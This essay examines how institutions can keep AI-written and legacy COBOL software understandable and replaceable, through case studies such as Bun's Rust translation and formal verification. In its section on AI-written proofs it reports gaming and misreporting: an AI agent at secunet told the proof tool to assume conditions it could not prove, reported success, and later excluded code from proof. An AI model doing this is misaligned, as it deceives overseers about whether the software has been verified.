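Fable 5 also came back on different terms. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Anthropic had added a filter for sensitive requests and warned that it might block some legitimate coding work. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because many tasks now went to the older Opus 4.8. Nobody had independently verified those results. Anthropic planned to make subscribers pay separately for Fable 5 from July 8, then extended their access to July 12 after complaints.

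Suppliers can also restrict access for reasons of their own. In spring 2026 Anthropic removed Claude Code from some paid accounts, and Orosz asked whether a shortage of computing capacity was the reason.

Suppliers also retire older models, usually after giving notice. A customer can plan for this but has to check that the replacement does the same work acceptably. Even a model that stays on sale may change. The builders interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said a supplier's update could make their agents better or worse when they had changed nothing themselves. Some had written instructions to compensate for an old model's weaknesses, and these then limited the stronger model that replaced it.

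An institution that relied on a COBOL programmer could lose that one person's work if the programmer resigned, fell ill or demanded more money. When institutions rely on an AI model to maintain their code, a government or supplier can withdraw it from thousands of them at once, and many of them will then want the same substitute.

### A replacement that can start today

A good reply to these worries is that a successor model can read the same code within hours, whereas the person who replaced a retired IRS programmer needed years. If Anthropic withdraws a model, a bank can give its code to another company's model over the weekend. On this view, the bank is less dependent than it was in 1995, when perhaps two people knew how its interest calculation worked and both were nearly 60.

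The reply is right about a single model or supplier. In most such arrangements the customer owns the code and any capable model can read it, so customers have reason to leave a supplier that raises its price too far. Owners of COBOL systems seldom had a competing group of veteran programmers to turn to.

But reading a program quickly is different from knowing it as a veteran does. Rohde cites research in which models did worse when relevant facts were in less prominent parts of a long text. A new model also starts without what people told the old one in conversation, unless the bank kept those records. The old model may have settled hundreds of small questions, such as which weeks count towards a limit. Its successor can see the results in the code but may have to guess which were deliberate. A new employee would have the same difficulty, but she could ask her colleagues.

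The bank also has to decide whether to trust the successor. Suppose the successor reads the program in three hours and proposes a different repair from the one the old model would have made. Someone has to work out which is right. If the tests cover the difference between them, that may take minutes. If they don't, and the staff stopped studying the code years ago, the bank can ask a third model but will have no good way to judge that answer either.

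The bank can replace any particular model fairly easily, but may still be unable to maintain its programs without one. It may not notice this dependence while a capable model is available at an acceptable price. A COBOL owner tended to lose its experts one by one over many years, which left time to train successors if it chose to pay for them. If the bank lost access to all suitable models at once, perhaps because of an export order that covered foreign banks, its programs would keep running, but its staff would have to start learning them just when they needed to change them.

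## Whether AI can recover the understanding that people have lost

A bank that has lost its experts could ask an AI model to read the old code and teach it to new staff. If this works, the COBOL experience is a poor guide to the future, because the institutions that got into trouble with old systems had no cheap way to reread the code. It is also encouraging that institutions reread and repaired enormous amounts of old code in the 1990s, without today's AI models and against a fixed deadline.

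### The year-2000 repairs

To save storage, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often wrote years with two digits. A program would calculate the age of a woman born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but as 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. A COBOL field declared without a sign would store −35 as 35, and a pension program might then not pay her because her recorded age was too low.

Most institutions made the repairs in much the same order. They first listed their programs, data files and connections to other organisations. Next they searched the code for dates, using tools that looked for names such as `YY` or `BIRTH-DATE` and followed the values from one field to the next. Then they repaired what they found, either by widening the year field to four digits or by adding a rule that, for example, read 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. Finally they set the clocks on test machines forward and ran the programs through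 the new year and February 29, 2000.

Even a well-prepared agency could leave systems out of its inventory. The Social Security Administration had started work in 1989, earlier than most, but GAO found in 1997 that the agency's initial assessment had left out the computers of the state offices that decide disability claims on its behalf.

The White House budget office put the federal government's costs at about $8.5 billion. The Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that the whole country would spend about $100 billion. These sums included new equipment as well as repairs to old code.

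Very little failed on January 1, 2000. Critics have pointed out that countries that prepared much less also had few failures, so the spending may not all have been necessary. Still, institutions changed old programs on a huge scale, including many whose authors had left, without breaking their payrolls and pensions. Weizenbaum's claim that such programs become "immune to change" therefore looks too strong.

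But finding a date in a program is much easier than finding out what a rule is for. Everyone knew how the dates should work before opening a file, because every bank and every state uses the same calendar. The faults had a recognisable form, and a programmer could test a repair by changing the clock. She had no name to search for if she wanted to know why a rule existed, and she could fix every date in a benefits program without learning why it stopped paying after 26 weeks.

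Institutions also had more people to ask in 1998 than they do in 2026. A programmer who started work in 1970 at the age of 22 is now 78, but in 1998 he was 50 and could come back for a year for good pay.

AI makes this kind of search far cheaper. The Social Security Administration has 60 million lines of COBOL, or 600 million tokens at ten tokens a line. Claude Fable 5 could read them all once for about $6,000 at its July 2026 price. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years. Even a hundred readings by the model would cost little compared with the bills of the 1990s. An agency can now afford to search for every place where its programs depend on a 26-week limit.

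### How AI tools explain old code

An AI model can take in only so much text at once, and large COBOL systems exceed any such limit. Lei, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, got around this by having two models build an explanation from the bottom up. One had learned to read code, including COBOL, and the other edited and combined what it wrote. The method works roughly as follows:

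1. Split each program into paragraphs, COBOL's name for small named blocks of instructions.
2. List the data each paragraph uses and the other paragraphs it calls.
3. Have the code model explain each paragraph in about 75 words.
4. Start with the paragraphs that call no others, and work upwards, adding each explanation to those of the paragraphs that depend on it.
5. Combine the paragraphs into an explanation of the file, then trace which files call which and combine those into an explanation of the whole project.

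Suppose a paragraph called `CHECK-LIMIT` calls another called `COUNT-WEEKS`. The first explanation of `CHECK-LIMIT` may cover only its two actions, running `COUNT-WEEKS` and then stopping payment above a limit. After the fourth step, it also covers how the program counts a week. However, a mistake about `COUNT-WEEKS` spreads to every explanation built on it.

*CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another difficulty, which is that COBOL programs declare data in one part and use it in another, so a reader who sees only the instructions can miss important limits. For example, a field declared as `PIC 9(3)` holds three digits, so a count past 999 loses its first digit. The tool looks up the declarations a section needs, explains them in plain language and then summarises the section. It runs on small models that a company can keep on its own machines, which matters to banks that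 are not allowed to send their code to an outside supplier.

Training these models required examples of COBOL with correct descriptions, and hardly any are public. The researchers had a large model write COBOL for 10,924 ordinary programming exercises and kept the 3,764 programs that compiled and passed all their tests.

### What the studies measured

Lei and colleagues tested their method on 14 open-source COBOL projects and compared it with the code model working alone. Lin and colleagues used theirs to summarise 200 sections of confidential business code, which a company had chosen from systems it was modernising. They compared their method with a much larger model that the company already used.

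| Study and material | Judge | Criterion | New tool | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, paragraphs | GPT-4o | Overall, out of 10 | 6.01 | 5.57 |
| Lei and colleagues, short files | GPT-4o | Purpose, out of 10 | 6.68 | 6.41 |
| Lei and colleagues, short files | GPT-4o | Functionality, out of 10 | 6.30 | 5.69 |
| Lin and colleagues, sections | Three engineers | Accuracy, out of 4 | 3.20 | 3.06 |
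| Lin and colleagues, sections | Three engineers | Completeness, out of 4 | 3.08 | 2.85 |

The gains over the comparison models are modest. The scores from GPT-4o, an AI model, are hard to interpret because nobody can say how useful an explanation rated 6 out of 10 would be to a maintainer. GPT-4o was also rating text that GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model, had helped to write.

The human checks are more informative. Two of the researchers scored a sample of 72 file explanations from 0 to 1 against the original programmers' comments. The explanations averaged 1.00 for what the file does and 0.85 for what it is for. In a sample of 54 paragraphs, the researchers found almost no invented claims. On this evidence, even the fairly weak models of 2025 could describe small pieces of COBOL correctly most of the time.

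The three engineers in the other study each had over ten years of COBOL experience and didn't know which model had written which summary. On their scale, a 3 for accuracy meant only minor imprecision and a 2 meant notable errors or unsupported claims. An average of 3.20 is therefore good, but the scores varied enough that some summaries must have scored below 3. A maintainer who relied on these summaries would sometimes get a worse one without knowing it.

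Newer and larger models would probably do better than either tool, so these scores shouldn't be read as a ceiling.

### Why the tests may flatter the tools

COBOL makes up 0.0186% of The Stack v3, a very large public collection of code, according to Lin and colleagues. That is about one token in 5,400. Banks and governments keep most other COBOL code private, and the code they publish may be tidier than the code they run.

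The choice of examples can make the task even easier. Lei and colleagues needed accurate comments to compare the models' explanations with, so they kept only 168 of 299 files and 243 of 2,316 paragraphs. Code with accurate comments has probably been looked after more carefully than code with wrong or missing ones, and maintainers most need help with neglected code. Half of the 14 projects came from IBM, which sells mainframes and employed two of the authors. The projects are also public, so the models may have been trained on the code and its descriptions.

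Some researchers have tried to make up for the shortage by having AI write realistic imitations of old programs. In *Spec2COBOLRot*, Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher (2026) had one agent write a clean COBOL program from a description and another make it worse, using 26 patterns taken from real code. They modeled the results on 14 payroll programs from a working system, with a median length of 4,660 lines. The largest had 28,387 lines and 1,678 `GO TO` statements, which send the computer to another place in the program and make the order of execution hard to follow.

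Even after this treatment, experts with decades of experience thought the results "arguably too clean" for industrial COBOL. For example, the artificial programs closed their `IF` statements properly, whereas real ones often rely on a full stop that is easy to misplace. When the agent had to produce a very large program, it often repeated similar paragraphs. Old programs have usually grown because people kept adding exceptions for real cases, and each exception may have its own reason. Good results on artificial programs therefore don't show that a tool can handle those exceptions.

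The 200 confidential sections address this problem best so far, because they came from working business systems. But the company selected them, its own engineers graded the results, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test. No one appears to have published an independent trial in 2026 on a government's or bank's own COBOL. The published evidence therefore shows that AI can describe isolated pieces of COBOL well, but not how well it can explain a system the size of the IRS's Master File.

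### Behaviour, reasons and a person who knows

Suppose that a state's benefits program contains this line:

`IF CLAIM-TYPE = "S" AND START-MONTH = 2 ADD 1 TO MAX-WEEKS.`

An AI model could easily describe what this code does. If a claim of type S starts in February, the program raises the limit on payments from the usual 26 weeks to 27. That description is correct, and a maintainer could confirm it by running two invented claims.

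Two different reasons could explain the rule. Type S may mean seasonal workers, and the legislature may have given them an extra week in winter. Or another program may once have counted the first week of these claims twice, and a programmer in 1987 may have raised the limit by one to cancel the error. If someone fixed the double counting in 1991 and forgot this line, the state has been paying a week too many ever since.

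The line and its description are the same in both cases, but if the state deletes the line, it will stop an overpayment in one case and break the law in the other. An AI model that has only the code will probably guess the explanation involving seasonal workers.

Lin and colleagues seem to have anticipated this danger. They instruct the model not to infer the business meaning of a data field unless it is explicit in the code. That makes the descriptions more trustworthy, but they leave out any reasons that the code doesn't contain.

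The other study gives a real example from one of its projects, zECS, a caching service that keeps copies of data so that other programs can fetch them quickly. The AI explanation covered the web requests that the files handle but missed what the service was for. The researchers think this wider purpose couldn't be worked out from the code alone. The reason for a single line is usually even harder to guess than the purpose of a whole system.

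AI could still recover many reasons that people now treat as lost, because it can search old records as well as code. The state may have its 1987 statutes, old versions of the program, boxes of scanned memos and the minutes of a legislative committee. No employee has time to read all of that to explain one line, but an agent could do it overnight. If it found the old counting error in a 1986 version of the other program, that would be strong evidence for the workaround. The IRS still has a document explaining why two of its core programs are separate, and other agencies probably have similar papers that nobody has connected with the code. The ability to search such records is perhaps the best reason for optimism about old systems, and the search would fail only where nobody wrote the reason down or somebody threw the record away.

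Suppose the agent finds the memo and writes an accurate paragraph about the line. The state now has a correct record, but it may still have nobody on staff who understands the program. A maintainer who reads the paragraph learns about one line. To judge a proposed change, she has to know how that line fits with hundreds of others, and she can't learn that from summaries she never reads.

But an AI system that answers questions at any hour could be a very good teacher. The two people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who questioned the AI about its code did very well on the quiz. The IRS spends years training a Master File developer. Some of that time must be spent waiting for a busy colleague to explain something, so an AI teacher could plausibly shorten the training considerably.

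Nobody has tested whether AI can restore people's understanding of COBOL programs. Lei and colleagues suggest that their AI explanations will help new developers contribute without long experience, but they evaluated only the explanations, not how well developers understood the code after reading them. A simple trial would give two groups of newcomers the same old program, one with AI explanations and one without. A month later, both groups would predict, without AI, how the program handles some unusual claims. If the group given explanations did clearly better, AI would have helped restore understanding as well as documentation.

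### Social Security keeps its COBOL

An institution might skip all this and have AI translate its programs into a modern language. The largest such plan was for the Social Security Administration. In March 2025, WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to move the agency off COBOL within months. One of the agency's technologists feared "invisible errors and omissions". heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund* reported that the team apparently meant to use AI for the translation, and that more than 65 million people depended on the agency's payments. The agency had begun its own five-year migration in 2017 but stopped it in 2020 because of the pandemic.

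By April 2026 the Social Security Administration was defending COBOL. Its *FY27 Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of the agency's budget request to Congress, says COBOL handles more than a trillion dollars in payments a year without rounding errors and warns that a large translation effort would bring "enormous destabilization risks". The agency plans to use newer technology for new features and to keep COBOL where it thinks the language works best.

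Lin and colleagues write that the 2025 plan "ultimately failed". The page of the budget document they cite gives the agency's reasons for preferring not to attempt a large translation, but describes no attempt that failed. It is fair to say that the quick migration hasn't happened and that the agency no longer seems to want it.

The agency's main argument is about checking the new system. It would have to run the old and new programs side by side for a long time, because some events happen only once a year. Benefits normally rise with the cost of living each January, for instance, so a comparison from February to November would never test that calculation. AI can shorten the translation from years to days, but it can't shorten the wait for January. The agency could simulate a January with test data, as institutions did for the year 2000, but it would then have to be sure that the data included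 every kind of pensioner.

Espinasse and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this caution. Their second agent was supposed to make each program messier without changing its results, but the results changed in four of nine runs. The researchers deliberately did not require the agent to compare results after every change, and they think such checks would have helped. They also asked for worse code, which no agency would do. But all nine programs compiled and ran, so checking only for that would not have revealed the errors.

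### Throwing the program away

Naur advised discarding a dead program and having a new team solve the problem from scratch. The team's theory would then match its code, because the team would have formed the theory while writing the code.

This advice was expensive to follow in 1985, but an agent can now write a new version of a program in days. An institution could even generate a new version each time the rules change instead of maintaining its code.

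Ginac objects that a team learns little from watching an agent do the rewriting, and he is right if the agent also decides what the program should do. But much of the work on a benefits program consists of making those decisions, such as what happens to someone who moves to another state in the middle of a claim. If officials and programmers settle such questions themselves and the agent only writes the code, they will learn a good deal about the problem, which was a large part of what Naur meant by a theory. They still won't know where the program handles each case, but that may matter less than it did in 1985, because an agent can search the code for them.

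A fresh start can also drop rules the state still has to follow. A team that writes a new program from the statute will leave out the line about February claims if the statute doesn't mention it. That helps the state if the line was a forgotten workaround, but if it came from a court settlement that nobody remembers, the state will start underpaying people and may not find out for years. Translating the old program line by line avoids this risk but, as with the IRS's conversion, keeps the old mistakes too.

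### Half a million lines in eleven days

The most impressive translation so far is that of Bun, a set of tools for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in a language called Zig. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated it into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so this is a firm's account of its own product.

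He wanted to switch because Bun kept crashing or wasting memory when programmers made mistakes in releasing memory that the program had finished with. Zig leaves this task to the programmer. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Part of the benefit therefore came from an automatic check that works whether or not anyone understands the code.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust. The discussion produced a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two other agents reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found that the new code would release the same memory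 twice, although it compiled and looked plausible.

Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, or individual checks on a result. The suite was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. The agents kept working until every test passed. Lin and colleagues still cite a study in which the best model succeeded at only 8.1% of translations from real projects. Bun's translation suggests that this figure is far out of date, at least for a project with tests this thorough.

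The change added more than a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need over 5,000 hours to read them, or about two and a half working years. Sumner doesn't claim that anyone read them all. He read the guide and the plan for memory, and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he usually corrected the instructions and had the agents redo the work.

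Anthropic's coding tool has used the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed". Willison, who quotes him, found signs of the new version in his own copy of the tool. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, reports that the new version handled memory leaks and a connection failure that had troubled the company on the old one. The public release followed on August 20. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the announcement by Sumner and four colleagues, claims 1,517 newly passing tests of compatibility with Node.js, an older rival.

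The developers also had many faults to fix. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of one week's changes in mid-May, counts 36 security problems that they repaired. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the update that Sumner announced on September 4, fixed 202 issues. It isn't clear how many of these came from the translation. The Zig version had a long list of faults too, and large projects fix old ones in every release. The numbers can't be used to judge the new code until someone sorts the faults by origin. So far there is no public sign of a disaster, which is decent evidence that the translation worked, given that the program has over 22 million downloads a month.

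It is harder to say whether anyone understands the result. Changelog's *Security hardening and crash fixes land* (2026) describes how Sumner's team traced a rare crash that happened only under heavy use to the way the program allocated memory, and then reorganised that code. A person or an agent could evidently still find a difficult fault, but it is unclear from the summary how much of the diagnosis a person did.

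Unlike most COBOL systems, Bun was also a living program in Naur's sense, because its designer, Sumner, was in charge of translating it. He asked for Rust that closely followed the structure of the Zig, partly so that his team could go on maintaining it. Most of what the team knew about the old version should therefore still be true of the new one. Because people already understood Bun, its translation can't show whether AI can rescue a program that nobody understands. It doesn't refute Ginac either, since Sumner had learned years earlier, when he wrote the original by hand.

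A state with an old benefits program could copy the rest of the method, but it would need the tests first. Bun's tests record what people decided the program should do, and where the tests left something out, the developers could often check how Node.js behaves. The state could have an agent run a million invented claims through the old program and save the answers, which would take days. Some of those answers would be strange, such as a 27th week of benefits for certain claims that start in February. A person would have to find out whether each strange answer came from the law or from an old mistake, and until then the new program would have to keep paying those claims as the old one did.

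## Ways to keep software explainable and replaceable

A state that has an old benefits program translated still has to find out which of the program's strange answers come from the law. This would be easier if its staff had kept up their knowledge of the program. Ginac distinguishes measures that build understanding, such as having a developer work out a change without AI, from measures that only limit the harm when understanding is missing, such as tests, access restrictions and extra approvals. For example, a second reviewer may stop a bad change without anyone learning more about the program.

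Ginac doesn't claim that any of his measures has been shown to work. Until someone tests them, the best way to judge each one is by whether it would have prevented the losses seen in COBOL systems and whether people could sustain it at the speed AI writes code.

### A named person who can explain the change

Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-written change before it goes into use. Tavantzis and colleagues call such a rule a comprehension gate. One practitioner in their review wants the developer to explain how a change can fail and why she chose that approach. Another describes setting up the coding agent to quiz the developer and block the change until she can explain it.

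At the company He et al. studied, the average developer submitted about 44 changes a month. If she had to spend 20 minutes explaining each change to a colleague, it would take each of them about 15 hours a month. If she had to explain only the most important tenth of her changes, it would take each of them about an hour and a half.

The explanation becomes a formality if the person explaining the code just reads out the agent's summary. A listener can make that harder to do by asking about a case the summary leaves out, such as a claimant who moves to another state. Signing off a change without understanding it is even easier. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted work and forbids AI agents to sign it off. A person is therefore responsible for each change, but may not understand it.

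*Vibe Coding* also describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, during which changes to about 335 critical systems needed review by two people and a formal approval. Amazon has denied introducing special approval rules for AI-assisted work, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the paper's account, since rules for critical systems could apply whether or not AI was used. Amazon doesn't appear to have published the reset's results.

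Named experts alone would not have kept the COBOL systems understandable. The IRS had exactly one expert for each of ten functions, and its auditors counted this as a danger. At least one other person has to learn what each expert knows. One practitioner therefore recommends a quarterly audit that selects frequently changed AI-written files and tests whether two engineers can explain each one.

### Working out some changes without AI

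Ginac proposes that a developer who is new to a system, however senior, should work out a change by hand and defend it before using AI on that part of the system. Developers who already know the system would work out the most consequential changes again themselves instead of only reviewing them. The institution would decide in advance which changes count as most consequential, for example all those that touch live data.

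All the participants interviewed for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* said they generally understood generated code less well than their own. Three were certain that no amount of effort could close the gap, especially with complex code. These are opinions, but the participants had also found fewer planted errors in AI-assisted programs.

This measure slows a team down. If a change takes ten times as long by hand as with an agent, a team that works out 5% of its changes by hand will need 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times as long for the same output. Under that time pressure, developers may choose the easiest changes to do by hand, or look at the agent's solution first. Some AI tools offer a quicker version, in which the developer writes a few small pieces and the agent does the rest. *Vibe Coding* notes that nobody has evaluated whether this closes the gap.

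The COBOL programmers worked out everything by hand, and institutions still lost that knowledge when the programmers left. Unaided work can therefore prevent non-construction, where nobody ever understands the code, but it does not stop knowledge from being lost through attrition.

### Overlapping tenures

The obvious remedy for attrition is to hire successors before the veterans leave. If each maintainer stays for ten years and overlaps with her successor for two, a new one starts every eight years, so the institution pays 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as much in salaries for the post. Overlapping hires would probably have helped the IRS more than any other measure. The agency had trained its own people until budget cuts ended the training.

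Ginac warns that two people can share an office for two years and pass on very little knowledge if coding agents do the work. They would therefore have to work through some changes together. One practitioner suggests that colleagues retype a complicated AI-written algorithm and discuss it as they go. Nobody could retype and discuss 20,000 lines a week, but this would be possible for the calculation that decides how much a claimant receives.

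### Written reasons

Storey recommends short decision records that state what a team decided, why, and what it rejected. People should write them when they make the decision, because the reasons may be impossible to recover later. For the line that gives some February claims an extra week, the record might have been:

*Adds a week to seasonal claims starting in February, because the weekly program counts their first week twice. Remove when that program is corrected.*

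A programmer could have written this in five minutes in 1987. Whoever corrected the other program in 1991 would then have had a chance to remove the line, and the state might have avoided 35 years of overpayments.

Judging by legacy systems, writing down the reasons behind the code gives the most benefit for the effort of all these measures, because later maintainers most often fail to recover those reasons. But many owners of COBOL systems once had documents and then lost them or stopped updating them. Storing each record beside the code and requiring developers to update both in the same change helps prevent this.

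AI agents can draft records as fast as they write code, so volume is less of a problem, but they may invent plausible reasons. Storey warns that generated documentation can replace understanding with the appearance of it. If the agent chose the number 26 without a human decision, the record should say so, so that a later maintainer doesn't look for a statute behind it. Tavantzis and colleagues also report a proposal to track the share of a system's rules whose reasons nobody knows. This measure would be useful as long as people don't lower it by entering stock reasons such as "required by policy".

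### Code beside the law

Catala, a programming language for laws and regulations, makes it easier to trace rules to code because lawyers and programmers can put each piece of code next to the legal text it applies.

*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) illustrates an advantage of the Catala language with an invented income tax. The ordinary rate is 20%. Households that earn up to $10,000 pay 10%, and those with three or more children pay 15%. The rules don't settle what a poor household with three children should pay. A COBOL programmer or a coding agent would probably pick one of the two rates, perhaps without noticing that both apply. A Catala program reports a conflict, and a lawyer can then decide which rate to use.

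Their tool, CUTECat, looks for such cases automatically. It runs the program on one household and records which conditions determined the result. It then reverses one condition and uses a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, to find a household that fits the changed set. For France's housing benefits, it generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time. The researchers also planted 20 errors in a restricted version of the program, and the tool found all of them.

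Those errors left some households without a rule or gave them two at once. But if a programmer had typed 51% instead of 15%, the program would have run with no error message. So someone still has to compare the amounts with the law, and CUTECat makes this easier by choosing round sums where it can.

A second version of the rules can also expose mistakes in the first, though accounts of one such case differ on which program had the mistake. *Closing the Loop* (2026) credits Catala with revealing a bug in France's official software for family benefits. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that the Catala version matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, a separate model of the benefit system.

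Colorado's 900 wrong rules would have been easier to find if each had been written beside the law it was meant to implement, because a reader could have compared the two. But linking code to law takes lawyers' time, and an agent can produce links faster than lawyers can check them. Even a link to the right section of the law is little evidence that the code is correct if nobody has compared them.

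### A payment between zero and the cap

Suppose that a state pays unemployed people half of their former weekly wage, less anything they earn part-time, up to a legal cap of $450. A lawyer adds a requirement that no payment may ever be negative or exceed the cap. The program calculates:

**payment = max(0, min(450, former wage ÷ 2 − part-time earnings))**

For a claimant who used to earn $500 and now earns $300 part-time, the program calculates $250 − $300 = −$50 and raises the result to zero. For one who used to earn $2,000 and now earns nothing, it calculates $1,000 and lowers the result to $450.

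A property-based test might generate 10,000 claims and check that every payment is between $0 and $450. Suppose another part of the program adds $25 for dependants after the $450 cap is applied, so that some people receive $475, but this happens in only one generated claim in 100,000. The chance that the test finds the error is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. With a million claims, it would almost certainly find it. Passing the test shows that none of the generated claims broke the rule, and it is stronger evidence that the program follows the rule when more claims are tested.

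Formal verification can cover every claim. Let x be the amount the program has calculated before it applies the limits. The smaller of 450 and x can't exceed 450, and the larger of 0 and that result can't be negative or exceed 450. The requirement therefore holds for every x, provided that nothing changes the payment afterwards. Trying to prove it for the whole program would fail at the $25 for dependants and lead the programmer to the error. A computer can do much of this work. *Closing the Loop* describes asking a solver whether any input would make the tax owed negative.

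The proof holds for any x, so it would also hold if the program divided the wage by three, or paid everyone nothing. The lawyer needs further requirements to rule out such errors. If she doesn't know the right amount for a complicated case, she can still require a sensible relation between two results. For example, if two claimants differ only in their former wage, the one who earned more should not receive less. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) describes AI-written tax software that its developers tested using such relations, drawn from tax law.

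Neither the test nor the proof shows that $450 is the right cap. If the legislature raised it to $475 in July and nobody updated the specification, the program would still pass both and underpay people every week. Someone has to read the statute and, ideally, compare the program's results with independent evidence, such as appeal decisions. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* found no earlier study that checked coded rules against independent records of real outcomes across different versions of the law.

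### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs have been rare in ordinary software because specialists had to write them by hand, as *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains. AI is now greatly reducing the work of writing them.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), the most useful report from a company, describes how AI agents at secunet, a German security firm, wrote nearly all of about 78,000 lines of security software. A proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions about the code. For one component, Philipp compares about six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer. He estimates from this comparison alone that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable manual verification.

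For most components, the proofs ruled out faults such as reading outside the program's memory, but did not show that the results were right. In one component, the agent swapped two items in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the items, and the error appeared only when secunet tested the program with independently written software. The agent also evaded checks. When it couldn't prove some conditions, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After new instructions forbade this, it excluded code from proof in many places. People therefore have to read the specification, the assumptions and the exclusions, even if they don't read the rest of the code.

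Agents have had mixed success on larger sets of programs. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects to write and prove in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed 27, and the next best completed 8. Ten were not completed by any agent, with or without finished code to start from. Newer models would probably do better. The agents failed most often on requirements that a result account for every relevant input. For a benefits agency, this might be the requirement that the monthly run cover every eligible claimant.

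The 43 projects had 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, or nearly four per function. If people have to check every specification, that work replaces much of the reading that AI was supposed to save. Careful reading also misses errors. Ye and colleagues had reviewed every specification by hand, but agents still helped find errors in the material by proving that some requirements were impossible to meet or that the supplied code violated them.

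A proof can also cover less of a program than people assume. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the language, reports that an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. Liang (2026) reports in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* that the work took about 660 agent sessions over two months. The main proof shows that compressing and then decompressing any file below about a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also meet that condition, so the developers needed other checks.

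In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the software researcher kirancodes had an AI agent run 105 million tests on a library with proofs checked in Lean. The tests found no memory faults in the library's own code. They did find one bug in the software that every Lean program relies on, and another in the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had tried to prove correct.

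The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean show a bogus proof of the theorem as correct. Several independently written checkers exist for Lean, so an institution can run an important proof through more than one.

Formal verification handles large volumes of AI-written code better than any measure that depends on people reading it, because a computer can repeat the proof each time an agent rewrites the code. It might also have prevented the failure at Comair, since someone would have had to state the scheduling system's limit to prove that the system could never overflow. But it would not have preserved anyone's knowledge of why a rule existed.

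### Separable parts and a second supplier

An institution can also limit its dependence by making parts of its software replaceable. France's tax authority has done this with its income tax system, which uses programs in the authority's own language, M, and a compiler that dates from 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) report in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* that the system was becoming harder to maintain, partly because people with the necessary skills had left. They built a new compiler, Mlang, and checked it against the authority's private tests, which lawyers had written. It passed all 476 usable cases for 2018.

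The tax rules were separate from the compiler, so the researchers could replace the compiler without rewriting the rules. They had access to the rules because the tax authority had published its code. According to *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts*, that release made a formal version of the calculation possible. The authority seems to have adopted the new compiler, since code.gouv.fr's *Mlang* page lists a copy of it under the authority's name.

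Designing software as separable parts takes more work at the start, and the parts may still depend on each other. If 50 programs all change the same `PAY-FLAG`, nobody can safely replace one without studying the other 49. Rights to the code can also be of little use if a supplier hands over the program without the tests. A contract for AI-written software should cover the tests, the original requests, the decision records and the instructions people gave the agents.

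Changing the AI supplier may then be fairly easy. Philipp's project started with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and moved to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and he noticed no change in quality. He credits the proof tool, which stayed the same. The agents had also written what they learned into an instruction file, which the next model could use. This is one engineer's impression of new software, and a bank that had relied on one model for ten years might have more trouble.

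An institution can keep a second supplier at little cost by giving it a few real repairs each quarter. The second supplier offers no protection if both suppliers resell the same model. A second supplier was much less useful to owners of COBOL systems, because its staff would have needed years to learn the program.

### Drills

No institution appears to have published results from a drill in which staff repaired its software without their usual AI model. The closest thing is a test Ginac proposed, in which maintainers look for a planted fault without AI, but nobody has run it as part of his study.

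An agency could plant a fault in a copy of its benefits software and give the maintainers four hours to find it without AI. On another day, they could try to repair a different fault using a second supplier's model. If they succeed only in the second test, the agency can replace its supplier but still can't do without AI. If the service uses a model to decide claims, the drill should also include a day when staff decide them by hand.

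A one-day drill each quarter takes a team of eight 32 person-days a year, a little under 2% of its time. The drill becomes a formality if the team knows in advance which part will fail, so someone outside the team should choose the fault. Managers should also avoid scoring individuals. Tavantzis and colleagues warn that developers may hide gaps in their knowledge if employers use comprehension scores to judge them.

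Drills are especially useful for the rarely used parts of old systems. The IRS could use test data to run code that real returns trigger only once in ten years, while people who remember it still work there. A drill can also warn an agency about a staff shortage, but the IRS already knew it had too few developers, and someone would still have to pay for more.

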